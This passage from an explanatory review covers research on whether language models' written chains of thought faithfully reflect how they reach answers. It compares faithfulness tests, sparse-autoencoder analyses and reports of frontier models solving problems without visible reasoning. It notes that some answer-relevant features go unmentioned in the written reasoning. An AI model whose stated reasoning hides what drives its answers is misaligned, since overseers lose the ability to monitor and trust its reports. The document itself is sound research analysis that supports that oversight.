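If all the tests measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should also improve its scores on the rest. Among Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training on one improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two thirds. About half would have improved by chance even if the training had no effect on the other tests. The worst combination was the added-mistake and paraphrase tests. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 comparisons, probably because it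 rewards a model for reacting to changes in the text, while the paraphrase test rewards it for keeping its answer.

Another test changes the model instead of the text. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge stated in one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. This test was a better training target, and training on it improved the scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. That makes it useful for developers, but it doesn't prove that it measures faithfulness better. Sun and colleagues say they weren't trying to establish whether any of the measures is valid, and nobody has a correct account of a model's reasoning to compare them with.

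Tests of language models' explanations of their own answers also disagree with each other, as measures of feature attributions do. A developer who trains a model on one test and reports a higher score has shown that the model has improved on that test, and should report its results on several others too.

### Looking for the reasoning inside the model

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal numbers into features and identified those active in both cases. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

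Sharing many features was poor evidence that the features mattered. Answers with above-median overlap had an above-median fall in probability 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random active features, but a slightly smaller effect than removing the most strongly active features, shared or not. The shared features may therefore matter mainly because they are strongly active, and the result may reveal little about the chain of thought. The measure also does not assess the content of the written reasoning, so a model can score well even if its text omits something important. In some of the cases that Wang and colleagues examined, features that mattered for the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

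The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Researchers can't use Lanham and colleagues' tests on such answers, because there is no reasoning text to cut, reword or add mistakes to. They can still use the prediction test, which needs only an explanation and the model's answers to similar questions, but it can't show whether the explanation describes how the model found the answer.
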